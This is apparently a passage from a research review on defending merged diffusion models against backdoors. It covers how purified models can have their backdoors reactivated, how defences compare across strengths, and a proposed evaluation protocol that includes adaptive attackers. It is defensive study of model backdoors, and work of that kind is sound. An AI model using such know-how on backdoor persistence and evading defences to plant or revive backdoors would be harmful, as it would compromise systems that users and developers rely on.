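*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a very low ASR after a defence doesn't prove that the backdoor's features are gone. It measures how well a repaired model resists attempts to reactivate the backdoor, which it calls post-purification robustness. One test retrains the repaired model, and another assumes an attacker who can only query it.

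Many defences fail tests of this kind. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tried to reactivate backdoors in repaired vision transformers. Of the existing methods it compared, only PAM (one of the training methods in the LFPM comparison) gave strong protection, and only against some attacks. ANP and Shared Adversarial Unlearning were among those that failed. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, did best and was the only one that still worked when the attacker adapted to the defences. Because this result comes from the paper that proposed BI-BAU, an independent replication would be useful.

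ANP is also the only other method with zero ASR throughout the DiffSafeMerge comparison. That result may therefore be weak evidence that it removed the backdoors, although the reactivation tests used image classifiers, not diffusion models.

Nobody has published a reactivation test for DiffSafeMerge. One would be useful because the method shrinks contributions without necessarily deleting them, so a later merge or round of fine-tuning could strengthen what is left and bring the attack back. However, moving every weight most of the way to the reference might make this unlikely.

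A test that retrains the model on poisoned data needs a clean model for comparison, as in Tong and colleagues' test, because the retraining can plant a new backdoor as well as revive an old one.

### Comparing methods at every strength

The comparison table shows each method at one setting, but every defence in it can be made gentler or harsher. ANP's terrible FIDs and perfect ASRs suggest that it pruned too much. Results at one setting can't show whether lighter pruning would have kept the images usable and still stopped the attacks, or would not have worked at all.

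To compare defenses, an evaluator can run each one at several strengths and plot attack success rate (ASR) against clean quality. This works even when the methods' strength settings have different meanings. If one method's curve is lower everywhere, that method is better. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean quality the user is willing to give up.

Path-ASR, the measure from *From Parameters to Feature Space*, averages ASR over a range of strengths. This suits a defender who has no good way to choose a strength, but it can understate how well a method works when it selects a good one. Over the five strengths that Zhang and colleagues tested in one merge, DiffSafeMerge's average ASR is about 63% (author's calculation), although the defence selected full strength, where its ASR was zero. The average and the ASR at the selected strength measure different things, so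 a fair report would give both.

### A fairer protocol

Existing benchmarks cover only part of what is needed to test defences for merged models. Lin, Zhou and colleagues implement nine attacks and four defences for diffusion models and measure results on triggered and ordinary images separately, but none of the defences is designed for merging. Most of the other benchmarks they survey are for classifiers, with one for language models and one for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model.

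A protocol for merging defences could take the following form:

1. Fix the highest acceptable ASR and the measure of quality before running anything, so that nobody can choose the rule that suits the results.
2. Include the reference alone, equal shrinkage and ordinary clean fine-tuning among the baselines, and run every method over its full range of strengths.
3. Give each method the same clean images, the same merges to tune on and the same number of settings to try. Test on different images from those used for tuning, which DAM did not do.
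4. Divide the attacks by type, tune on some types and test on others. Count only merges in which the backdoor works without a defence, and aim for at least 35 of them.
5. Test a similar number of entirely clean merges, and report the worst loss of quality as well as the average.
6. Let an attacker adapt to each method, including the simple baselines, and report how well the adapted attack works on the undefended merge.
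7. Measure retention for each source, using sources whose skills differ from the reference's.
8. Try to reactivate the backdoor afterwards, with a clean model as a control.
9. Publish the results for every merge, with ASRs at several thresholds and a measure of image quality that allows for the sample size.

Zhang and colleagues publish every merge, including those with poor results, and match the sources, coefficients, seed, number of images and sampling steps between methods. Their matching rules don't cover clean data or tuning effort. This makes the comparison with clean fine-tuning hard to interpret, because DiffSafeMerge used only four or eight clean images and fine-tuning normally uses many more. They also describe their versions of DMM and MaxFusion as controls that don't reproduce every training choice in the originals.

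The full protocol would require generating a lot of images. Testing four methods at a single strength on 35 attacked merges and 35 clean ones would take 2.8 million ordinary images at 10,000 per model, about 96 times as many as the DiffSafeMerge tests needed to calculate FID (author's calculation). Using KID with 1,000 images per model would reduce the total to 280,000. An evaluator could reduce the number of images further by running the full strength curves on a few merges and using the rest only to check the chosen settings.
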